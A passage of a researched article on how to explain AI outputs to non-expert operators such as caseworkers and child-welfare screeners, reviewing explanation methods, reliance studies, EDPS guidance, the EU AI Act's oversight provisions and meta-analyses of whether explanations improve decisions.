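# Explaining AI outputs to non-expert decision-makers: design guidelines and the evidence for them

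## What operators need from an explanation

Public bodies, hospitals and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort cases: which benefits claims to check, which scans need urgent attention, which suspects are likely to reoffend. The output, typically a score, a category or a recommended action, often goes to a member of staff who decides what to do. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, includes an example from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, the country's public employment service used a profiling algorithm to put each jobseeker into one of three categories, which determined the level of support on offer. Client advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and the form of the output made it hard to judge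 whether the category suited the jobseeker.

Staff such as these advisers usually have no training in machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past cases. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to them and to others. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, traces the field back to systems of the 1970s and 1980s that ran on explicit rules and could output those rules in words. Some modern models, such as short decision trees, are still readable. Many others consist of millions or billions of numerical parameters, so an additional technique has to produce the explanation, and the operator then has to interpret that explanation as well as the model's output.

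For an operator, an explanation is any information accompanying an output that gives the reasons for it or indicates how much someone can rely on it. Examples include a chart of contributing factors and a statement of how often the system gets similar cases right.

### Operators and non-experts

An operator is the person who sees an AI system's output and must decide what to do about a case. Some writers use the word more narrowly. The EDPS reserves it for someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the operator monitors single outputs, domain experts review borderline cases and developers watch the system's behaviour over time. The wider meaning is more useful to a designer because it also covers the untrained caseworker who is unsure whether she may disagree with the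 system.

A non-expert is someone without training in machine learning or statistics, however well they know the work itself. The term covers both a nurse with twenty years' experience of the patients the system scores and a crowd worker (someone who does small paid tasks online, often as a participant in experiments) who first saw the task five minutes ago.

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to labels such as "layperson" and "end user". They consider separately what a person knows about machine learning, the data domain (such as medicine or benefits law) and the wider social setting. In each area, a person may have formal knowledge from textbooks, practical knowledge of tools, and personal knowledge from experience. A nurse, for example, has little knowledge of machine learning but a great deal of all three types of knowledge about patients.

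Domain knowledge helps people recognise an AI system's errors. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, asked 96 online participants, all native English speakers, to judge whether a neural network had correctly read handwritten digits. Half the digits were ordinary Arabic numerals and half were in Kannada, a script from southern India. Each image appeared with the network's answer and, as an explanation, three similar images from its training data. Participants recognised 77% of the network's errors on the Arabic numerals and 43% on the Kannada ones. The same people saw the same type of explanation for both scripts, so familiarity is the most likely reason for the gap. An experiment that gives crowd workers an unfamiliar task may therefore understate how many errors a nurse would catch in her own field.

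Domain experts can still struggle to read a chart that explains a model's output. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) interviewed 39 people about a model that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The participants were mushroom experts, students familiar with data analysis, and students of the social sciences and humanities. They thought aloud while looking at slides of several common types of explanation. The mushroom experts' main reaction was to feel overwhelmed. Some gave up on the slides and talked about fungal biology instead, either because they could not read the chart or because they considered its data worthless for identifying the species. These experts decide whether a mushroom is safe by identifying its species.

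### Types of explanation

A local explanation covers one output, such as why the system recommended refusing a particular loan application. A global explanation covers the system as a whole, such as how much weight it generally gives to income and credit history. Local explanations suit operators' work because operators decide single cases, but they usually don't show how often the system is wrong or which cases it handles badly. Operators also need some of that information to decide whether to believe an output.

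Feature attribution gives each input factor a share of the credit for a prediction. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output, and divides that difference among the factors. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation. Operators usually see the results of either method as a bar chart. A long bar for "recent change of address" means that this factor changed the score a lot. It is not evidence that moving house causes overpayments, or that the address on file is right.

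Example-based explanation shows the operator past cases that resemble the current one. A system that detects a tumour in an MRI scan might display earlier scans with the same diagnosis. Operators don't need statistics to use these examples, but they do need to be able to judge what makes two cases alike. In an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues, which Ford and Keane summarise, people who saw such examples rated a network's errors as less incorrect than people who saw none did, although they still recognised them as errors.

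A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change, for example that the system would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €200 more a month. An operator can compare it with the applicant's file. But it describes only one of the many changes that might have reversed the result, and a poorly designed method may produce one that makes no sense in practice, such as making the applicant younger.

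Explanations of any type vary in faithfulness and verifiability. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Verifiability is how easily an operator can use it to check whether the output is right. A faithful list of forty weights may contain nothing that a caseworker could check. A correct output can also come with a faulty explanation. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review published by the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) describes a model that chose diagnoses from medical images with high accuracy, sometimes above that of physicians. However, the reasoning it produced often misinterpreted the images, and a doctor who noticed this might reject a correct diagnosis.

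### Liking, understanding, relying and deciding

Designers who say that an explanation works may mean that operators like it, understand it, rely on the system appropriately, or make better decisions. Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on another. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results were often inconsistent across trust, usability, understanding and task performance.

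Explanations that people like are probably the easiest to produce. Ford and Keane's participants rated explanations of errors on Kannada numerals 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, about the same as for errors on familiar numerals (3.49), even though they recognised fewer than half of the Kannada errors. A designer who collected only the ratings would have missed this problem. Every participant saw explanations, so the study cannot show how people would have done without them.

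An operator understands an explanation when they can correctly say what it means and what follows from it, but people are poor judges of whether they understand. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) studied systems that answer questions about images and explain their answers in ordinary sentences. In two experiments, participants who read the explanations rated the system as more competent than participants who did not, even on abilities that were in fact limited. Some studies, such as *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), therefore measure perceived and actual understanding separately.

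Appropriate reliance, as Gaube and colleagues use the term, means intervening when an output is wrong and trusting the system when it works well. An operator can fail at this in two ways:

| | Operator follows the output | Operator rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| System is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Experiments have produced both. In one experiment that Barot reviews, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes then preferred human forecasts, even though the human forecasters' error rate was up to twice as high.

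The rate at which people agree with a system is not enough to tell whether they catch its errors. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. Suppose the system were right 95% of the time. If officers rejected only the wrong recommendations, their reliance would be perfect. If they rejected 5% of all recommendations at random, they would still agree with the system 95% of the time but catch only one error in twenty.

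The explanations operators like may also make them less likely to rely on AI appropriately. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) quotes end users who wanted plain language and systems that talk like a human being. It also cites work by Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes in which verbal explanations increased reliance, with a risk of overreliance, while numerical ones helped people identify errors.

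The person whose case is being decided needs better decisions, which depend on the operator and the system together. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating the combination as well as its parts. Even a good model may not improve an operator's decisions much. In a 2021 experiment, Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes, some of which came with a model's recommendation and an explanation. Barot reports that clinicians did about equally well with and without the recommendations, and worse than the model alone in both conditions. According to the EDPS, their accuracy fell significantly when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily interpretable explanation.

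### A flagged benefits claim

In a hypothetical case, a caseworker at a benefits agency opens a claim that a model has flagged for review. She has applied benefit rules for years but has no training in machine learning. She must decide whether to suspend payment while the agency investigates. Her screen shows a raw score of 0.91 and a chart of the weights given to twelve factors, such as months since the last change of address and number of employers in the past year.

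If she suspends payment and the flag was wrong, a household loses income to which it was entitled. If she keeps paying and the flag was right, the overpayment grows. (Claims that the model wrongly passed over never reach her, so no explanation on this screen can help with those.)

A numerical score may impress an operator more than it should. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a case study in which a robot explained its actions only with numbers, and participants without a background in AI took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. Barot points out that an operator has to know a score's scale and critical thresholds to make sense of it. Judging whether the score is right is even harder, because proposing a better number would usually mean repeating the model's calculation.

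From this screen the caseworker cannot tell:

- What 0.91 measures. It could be an estimated probability of overpayment, an estimated probability of fraud, or only a ranking of this claim against others.
- Whether 0.91 is high. If the model flags every claim above 0.90, this one barely qualified.
- How often claims with this score turn out to be in order. A confidence score is a number that the system attaches to one output to indicate how likely it is to be correct. Taking it at face value requires calibration, meaning that outputs marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Nothing on the screen indicates whether 0.91 is a confidence score at all.
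- What the weights are weights of. If the chart comes from SHAP and covers every input, the twelve bars add up to the gap between 0.91 and the model's average score. She could easily read a weight of 0.15 as a 15% chance of something.
- Whether the chart describes this claim or the model's behaviour in general.
- Whether the facts behind the factors are correct. One employer may appear in the records under two names.
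- What the model left out, such as a letter in the file that accounts for a gap in earnings.
- What would have to be different for the flag to disappear.
- Whether she is really free to reject it. In the Polish case some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Better wording alone would not settle the last of these, which is up to her managers. For the rest, research on non-experts and official guidance such as the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) point towards five recommendations to designers:

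1. Show few factors, figures and words, because each one adds to the operator's cognitive load, the mental effort of taking in and using what is on the screen.
2. Write the explanation in the ordinary language of the operator's own work.
3. Choose one number that bears on the decision and state what it means, if possible as a natural frequency, which is a probability in the form of a count of cases, such as 60 out of 100.
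4. Check that operators understand the explanation by giving them a comprehension test, a set of questions with right and wrong answers, on the task they will actually perform.
5. Train operators before they use the system, and include cases in which it fails.

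## What the published guidelines ask for

The EDPS treats explanation as one part of human oversight, in which at least one person monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The 2025 report that describes the Polish jobseeker case and the May 2026 checklist that builds on it are the two EDPS documents relevant to the five recommendations. Both are advisory, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding. The Act's most relevant provisions are Article 13, on the information that comes with a system, and Article 14, on human oversight. The current wording of Article 14 is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

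None of these texts sets out the five recommendations as a list. The table matches each recommendation with the nearest official wording and with the evidence that the text itself cites. ("ADM" in the EDPS's documents stands for automated decision-making.)

| Recommendation | Source | Wording | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few factors, figures and words | EDPS report (advice) | Avoid "providing excessive information to the operator" | None for the limit itself |
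| | EDPS checklist (advice) | Interface design "avoids overload" | None |
| | Article 13 (binding) | Instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" | None |
| Ordinary language | EDPS report (advice) | "simple, clear and intuitive language and visualisations" | One report, with no findings quoted |
| | EDPS checklist (advice) | "plain-language summaries of the ADM logic" | None |
| One number, with its meaning | EDPS report (advice) | Confidence scores "that help operators assess the reliability of their outputs" | An experiment on wrong suggestions in mammography |
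| | EDPS checklist (advice) | Outputs "are displayed with confidence scores" | None |
| | Article 14 (binding) | Enable people "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output" | None |
| Comprehension test on the actual task | EDPS checklist (advice) | "Usability and accessibility testing conducted with representative operators" | None |
| Training that includes failures | EDPS report (advice) | "A sample of cases of system failures" | Research on diagnostic aids in process control |
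| | EDPS checklist (advice) | "scenario-based exercises that incorporate known failure cases" | None |

A law does not need to cite studies. Three of the nine EDPS entries cite evidence, although the checklist builds on the 2025 report and may rely on that report's references.

### Gaps in the EDPS's advice

The EDPS asks for simple language but warns against over-simplifying, because operators still need a sufficiently detailed account of how the system works. It sets no word limit or reading level, and it gives no examples of text that is too simple or not simple enough. The only reference it cites for this advice is *From Policy to Practice* (2025), a report on prototyping the AI Act's oversight requirements by Ooms, Cools, Gils and Heymans of the Knowledge Centre Data & Society. The EDPS does not describe the report's findings, so a designer who reads only the guidance does not learn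 whether operators made better decisions with simpler text.

The checklist item on plain language is easier to satisfy than it looks, because it allows either a summary of the system's logic "or the reasoning for each decision under review". The hypothetical benefits agency could satisfy it with one paragraph saying that the model compares claims with earlier overpayments. The caseworker would learn nothing from that paragraph about the particular claim she is reviewing.

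The EDPS asks for a confidence score, but no item in its checklist covers whether the scores are accurate. The agency could relabel its raw score of 0.91 as "91% confidence" and satisfy the checklist without ever comparing past scores with what investigators found. The two EDPS documents and the provisions of Articles 13 and 14 quoted in the table contain no instruction to choose a single number, explain what it counts or use natural frequencies, so the case for that recommendation has to come from research.

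The 2025 report offers indirect evidence for confidence scores. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggested category for each. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. The EDPS proposes confidence levels as one possible safeguard, but the experiment, as the EDPS describes it, doesn't show whether they would have protected the radiologists.

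The items on testing also don't go as far as the recommendation. Usability tests and reaction times can show that a caseworker takes too long to find the override button, but not that she has misread a weight of 0.15 as a 15% chance of fraud. The item on simulated anomalies comes closest to testing understanding. Under it, an institution regularly inserts false cases into the workflow and records how accurately and quickly operators respond. But an operator who misses one may have been tired rather than confused by the explanation. These exercises are also meant to keep working operators attentive, so they happen too late to stop a bad design from going into use.

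Training has the strongest support of the five. Both documents recommend showing operators cases where the system failed. The 2025 report cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other information.

A good explanation would still not address most of the EDPS's concerns. In its 2025 report, the EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The operator needs a technical means of intervening, the information to evaluate the output, real authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the outcome to be fair. An explanation can supply the information. The EDPS also cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system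 designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. In the benefits case, the agency is the deployer. The Act also uses "operator" in its own sense, which includes deployers, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Under Article 14, the caseworker is a natural person "to whom human oversight is assigned".

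Under Article 13, a provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". A deployer is an organisation, so the agency's technical staff could understand the instructions while the caseworker never sees them.

Article 14 comes closer to her. According to the European Commission's text, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can:

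- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output, in any particular situation;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five. It would be hard to argue that the caseworker can interpret her output correctly if she cannot tell whether 0.91 is a probability or a ranking. But the Act does not require the system to show this on screen. Providers may build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, so a training session on the score might be enough.

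The Act sets a much more specific and easily checked rule for some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, than it does for the caseworker's screen. The deployer of one of these systems may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires deployers to tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system into the workplace, and to tell people when such a system plays a part in decisions about them, according to Taylor Wessing's summary. Deployers must also assign competent, trained staff to oversight, according to SAIG's guide to Article 14. An agency could tell a caseworker that a system is coming without explaining its outputs.

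These duties are not yet in force. Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the high-risk purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns products already covered by EU safety law. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law, set these dates when it postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Annex III includes decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits, so the earlier date would probably apply to the model in the benefits case.

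Until then an agency still has to comply with data protection law. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), points out that people have a right to human intervention in algorithmic decision-making and announces guidance on making that intervention meaningful. The authority had consulted companies, other organisations and experts on the guidance. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a guideline on human oversight that matches the Act's articles with practical steps. Such guidance helps organisations interpret the duties that the law sets.

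### Where the advice conflicts

Instructions that are both concise and complete are difficult to write. The EDPS's requirements for the screen pose the same difficulty, since it wants no excess information but also a confidence score, a clear rationale and enough detail about how the system works. In Meta's *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (2023), an account of an exercise on the draft Act, businesses stressed that the right level of detail varies greatly with the audience. Designers could put the few facts that bear on the decision on the screen and the complete account in a manual. Article 13 allows this, because its completeness requirement applies to the instructions for use.

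There is a deeper disagreement about whether explanations help at all. The 2025 report lists the belief that explainable AI improves human oversight as a flawed assumption, but later recommends that a system's decisions be explainable. The EDPS argues that explanation techniques mostly clarify routine decisions and may not expose a model's limits in unusual cases, when oversight matters most. It cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for the view that well-designed explanations can reduce overreliance, and Bansal and colleagues (2021) for the finding that explanations sometimes increase it. The EDPS also reports that people appreciate simple explanations most when the task is hard, but warns, based on the antidepressant experiment, that such explanations may lead people to accept wrong recommendations. It calls for a balance but does not say how a designer would recognize it.

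The report notes that many scholars would use a readable model, such as a decision tree, for high-stakes decisions. This removes any doubt about whether the explanation matches the model. The operator still has to find out how often the rules give the wrong answer.

Two of the checklist's recommendations conflict in a way that could matter more in practice. It recommends that an operator's job description state that she may override the system. For high-stakes decisions, it also recommends a formal procedure for settling disagreements between a person and "a high-confidence ADM system", with escalation to senior management where necessary. Suppose the agency follows both recommendations and treats any score above 0.9 as high confidence, but only 60 out of 100 claims with a score like 0.91 involve an overpayment. A caseworker who judged every claim correctly would have to start a dispute in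 the other 40 cases, whereas accepting the flag would require no further step. The procedure makes sense only if the agency has checked that its confidence scores are calibrated.

### What developers do with written guidance

All of this guidance is useful only if designers who read it can act on it. Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, tested whether they can with 124 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had some work experience as engineers or data scientists. The students designed explanations for a hypothetical device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device, a smartphone with a special lens, graded images of the eye from 0 (no disease) to 4 (severe). Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes.

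Each participant received one of six written policies at random. Half of the policies were a single sentence, adapted from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that called for plain-language documentation and clear, timely and accessible explanations. The other half added a detailed list of requirements, including non-technical language at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13 or 14) for untrained users. Some policies said their purpose was to preserve people's dignity, some said it was to help people and AI work together effectively, and some gave no purpose. Participants had about eight hours to produce web pages explaining the system in general and two individual diagnoses. They also had to assess whether they had complied with the policy.

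The researchers then judged every solution against nine of the requirements. They found that 82% included some evaluation of the model's accuracy, and 68% explained individual results in a way that at least a machine-learning expert could follow. Only 2% had explanations that were clear and accessible to the people who would use the device or receive its diagnosis. The long policy, which specified a reading level, did no better on this requirement than the short one.

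Most participants knew they were writing for non-experts. Nurses and doctors were among the intended readers of 81% of the solutions, and patients of 48%. Yet 79% of the solutions reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of ratings, and 59% included a confusion matrix, a table comparing a model's predictions with the correct answers. Nearly all highlighted parts of the eye image, often without explaining how to read the highlighting. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Abba Omar and colleagues had expected a good explanation to say little more than what the grade meant, that it might be wrong, and how to decide what to do next.

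Participants left out information that would have changed what a nurse did. Most solutions did not mention that the model was least reliable when it gave a grade of 2. Some included a table showing lower accuracy for certain groups of patients, but no advice to take extra care with those groups. A nurse would have needed a sentence such as "Refer patients with a grade of 2 for a second check, because the system often gets this grade wrong."

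Participants who had the detailed policy were more likely to mention the system's limitations, ways of reducing them, the personal data involved and how to report harm, although compliance with these requirements was still low overall. The policy's stated purpose had a detectable effect on only one requirement, disclosing limitations, which participants did more often when their policy mentioned collaboration between people and AI. A written requirement can therefore get people to cover a topic, but a list of requirements seems to do little to help them make the explanation understandable.

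Participants were also poor judges of their own writing. Thirty-one claimed to have evidence that their explanations met the language requirement, and the researchers agreed with two of them. Nobody offered credible evidence of the reading level, such as a readability score. One participant called the language "very plain and accessible" and gave as a reason that the text explained what a confusion matrix was. Another objected to the whole exercise: "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation". (A readability score would not have settled the matter either. "The score is 0.91" is an easy sentence to read.)

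The experiment has several limits. Every group had some policy, so it cannot show whether guidance is better than none. The participants were students doing homework. They had lessons on explanation techniques but none on the disease or on how clinicians talk to patients, whereas professional developers would usually know more about the field and meet more of their users. Some participants compared their policies with one another, which may have blurred the differences between groups. The 2% figure is the researchers' own judgment. They had interviewed clinicians and manufacturers, but they acknowledge that they may be harsher critics than patients or health workers would be. No nurse took a comprehension test on any of the explanations, so the true figure could be higher, though it would have to be much higher for the guidance to count as a success.

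Abba Omar and colleagues conclude that policies need to be backed by training or enforcement. They suggest that developers write down their goals for an explanation, look for any that compete, such as thoroughness and clarity, and revise the draft for one kind of reader. They also recommend visiting the workplace, interviewing staff and trying the explanation on an end user. These steps would address the most common fault they found, participants writing one explanation for several kinds of reader at once. They did not test the remedies.

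The EDPS's checklist could have the same weakness. A developer who believes that a summary is in plain language will tick the box, but on this evidence that belief is a poor guide to whether it is. An agency could instead ask for proof, for example that eight out of ten caseworkers could correctly say what the score meant and what to do next.

Regulators would find proof of this kind harder to collect than the usual paperwork. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that an assessor can check documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy against fixed standards, but that effective human oversight is harder to check this way. *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements* describes a choice between simple checklists that may not work and experiments that take a lot of resources and depend on the setting.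 It is also unclear when to repeat the tests. The EDPS advises institutions to re-evaluate their oversight procedures whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. Comprehension test results could go out of date in the same way, so an agency that retrains its model every year should expect to retest its caseworkers whenever the meaning of the score changes.

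## Deciding whether to explain, and which question to answer

Most of this guidance assumes that an operator should get an explanation. A designer should question that first, because an explanation takes time to read and can make a wrong output more convincing. To find out whether the explanation helps, the designer should compare operators who see the output with an explanation to operators who see the output alone. Comparing the first group to operators who have no AI would attribute the output's effects to the explanation.

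### Whether explanations improve decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate experiments. It covers 27 articles on classification tasks, where each decision was either right or wrong. It reports standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. People given an AI output with an explanation outperformed people with no AI by 0.52, a moderate effect, but outperformed people given the output alone by only 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means the average person with an explanation would outscore about 54% of people given the output alone, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

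Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, which is small enough to be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the true average could be zero. According to Haag, Schemmer and colleagues pooled nine articles in 2022 and found a similarly small effect that was not statistically significant.

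Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (pooled effect size 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because it compares experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

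Their newest analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People gained more from AI in experiments where it provided an explanation, but the gain was measured against people working without AI. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, since experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways too. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the result provides little evidence about a system that scores benefits claims.

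Explanations can change how people use an AI's output even when their average effect is small. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), participants classified beer reviews and Amazon reviews and answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They received feedback on their performance, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). AI advice improved their decisions. Adding explanations did not improve the decisions further, but it made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

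This pattern can look like success because it can raise overall accuracy. Suppose again that 60 out of 100 claims with a score like 0.91 involve an overpayment, and that an explanation raises caseworkers' acceptance of right and wrong flags alike by ten percentage points. For every 100 flags, they would accept six more right ones and four more wrong ones, so four more households would wrongly lose income. Caseworkers' accuracy would rise by two percentage points, even though they had become no better at telling right flags from wrong ones. A designer therefore needs separate results for right and wrong outputs.

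Explanations help in some settings. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people who inspected images of electronic products identified defects more precisely when the AI's output was explained. Both groups took about 4.5 seconds per image. One plausible reason for the improvement is that an inspector can look at the product and see whether the defect is there. An agency can't tell from average results on other tasks whether its caseworkers would benefit in the same way, so it would have to compare its own screen with and without explanations.

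### When to show only the output or only the evidence

Showing the output without an explanation is better when nothing in the explanation could change what the operator does. For example, if every flagged claim goes to an investigator whatever the caseworker thinks, she only needs to know where to send it, and a chart of the factors behind the flag would slow her down. The reasons may still belong in the file in case the claimant or an auditor asks for them.

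Leaving out the explanation may also be the better choice when the operator can't judge it. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was classifying images of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the system. Reasons that an operator can't assess are unlikely to give her that ability. A plain statement of what the output means and how often it is right would probably help her more, and her managers should ask what her review is supposed to add.

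When a system mainly finds facts that the operator could have found herself with more time, the screen could show the evidence without the score. A caseworker who reads "Tax records show wages from a second employer since April; the claim lists one employer" can begin checking at once. If she also saw a score of 0.91, she might assume that someone had already checked.

The evidence for this arrangement is thin. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes a nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people saw an explanation but no recommendation before they decided. Those who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from it than those who don't. The bird experiment is a reason for caution, because skilled people did better with the system's answer than without it. Even without the score, a screen that shows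 only the facts against the claimant will give the caseworker a one-sided picture.

### Finding the operator's question

Designers often begin by asking operators what they would like to know. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *The AI-DEC*, had 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management choose their most important needs from an existing bank of questions about AI systems. The workers then designed explanations with a deck of cards that offered options such as counterfactuals, examples and diagrams. This is a good way to collect candidates, but people may choose a question out of curiosity and never use the answer. A designer can narrow the candidates by working backwards from the decision:

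1. List the actions open to the operator.
2. Ask what fact would make her choose a different one. Closed cases are useful here, because operators can point to what changed their minds.
3. Drop everything that would not change her choice.
4. Write what remains as a question, and check that the system or the case file can answer it.

The procedure borrows the value of information from decision theory, where a fact that cannot change a choice has no value. If nothing remains after the third step, the operator does not need an explanation to make this decision. The procedure is a way of reasoning about the screen, and the result still has to be tested on operators.

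The first step is harder than it looks because operators may not know what their job is. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with specialists in psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches that let them concentrate, such as reviewing borderline cases or using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to find points it should not have awarded.

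The groups then sketched the interfaces they wanted on paper. Faas and colleagues identified four requirements from the groups' discussions: a clear understanding of their role, insight into the AI's abilities and decision process, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with colleagues and the AI. Nobody measured whether the sketched interfaces would have caught more grading errors. The workshops do show that, for an operator with a long queue, deciding which outputs to check may be more urgent than knowing why the system produced a particular one. An explanation attached to each of 82 grades would not help her decide which to check.

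### What child welfare screeners asked for and used

Operators also may not use what they ask for. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. These screeners decide whether reports of child abuse or neglect need investigation. The county was introducing a model that estimated how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years and converted the estimate into a score from 1 to 20.

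The researchers first watched the screeners work without the model. Teams spent five to ten minutes on each case, much of it weighing facts suggesting danger against facts suggesting safety. When the researchers added the score in a simulated session, teams tended to disregard it if it contradicted their own view. One team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

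In interviews, the screeners were sure they wanted to know why the model had given a particular score. They thought seeing the importance of each factor would help, and they wanted to know the steps the model took. They were also interested in what could change to reduce a child's risk, but they could not get this from the model, because it had learned which facts tend to occur with removal, not which ones cause it. Some screeners wanted to see similar past cases, while others thought this would be too much to take in.

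Zytek and colleagues designed five screens and showed them to the screeners. They then tried four of the screens with 13 screeners, who completed 73 case analyses and said which screens had helped with each one.

| Screen | What it showed | Screeners' initial reaction | Analyses in which screeners found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case details | How much each factor raised or lowered this score | The one that interested them most | 91.8% |
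| Factor distributions | Past cases with the same score, including the share of children removed from home | Too much information during a decision | 20.5% |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if some factors were different | Users might mistake it for advice or for cause and effect | 16.4% |
| Factor importance | How much each factor mattered to the model in general | Intuitive, but better for training | 0% |
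| Similar cases | What happened in cases with similar records | Could lead to biased decisions | Left out of the trial |

The sandbox came closest to the what-if explanations that screeners had asked for, but they seldom found it helpful. They had wanted to know what would make a child safer, but could use the sandbox only to see which changes would lower the score. The distributions screen did address the complaint about the score's meaning by showing what share of children with that score were later removed. Few screeners used it, perhaps because it also showed a large amount of other data.

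The factor list matched the way the teams already worked, but the trial does not show that it improved their decisions. The researchers used artificial data for the factors, so they had no real outcomes to check the choices against. They also ran the trial with 12 data scientists and social scientists who had never screened a case. This group found the list helpful about as often as the screeners did (90.7%), but said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of their analyses, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One of them did not understand the case description and deferred completely to the model. People can evidently find a factor list helpful whether they weigh the factors or simply follow the score.

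Some of the listed factors would have failed the third step of the procedure. One screener objected to a chart that showed two parents' missing dates of birth as a strong reason for a lower score. The chart may have been faithful to the model, but a missing date gave the screener no reason to leave a child's case uninvestigated.

### "Why this rather than that?"

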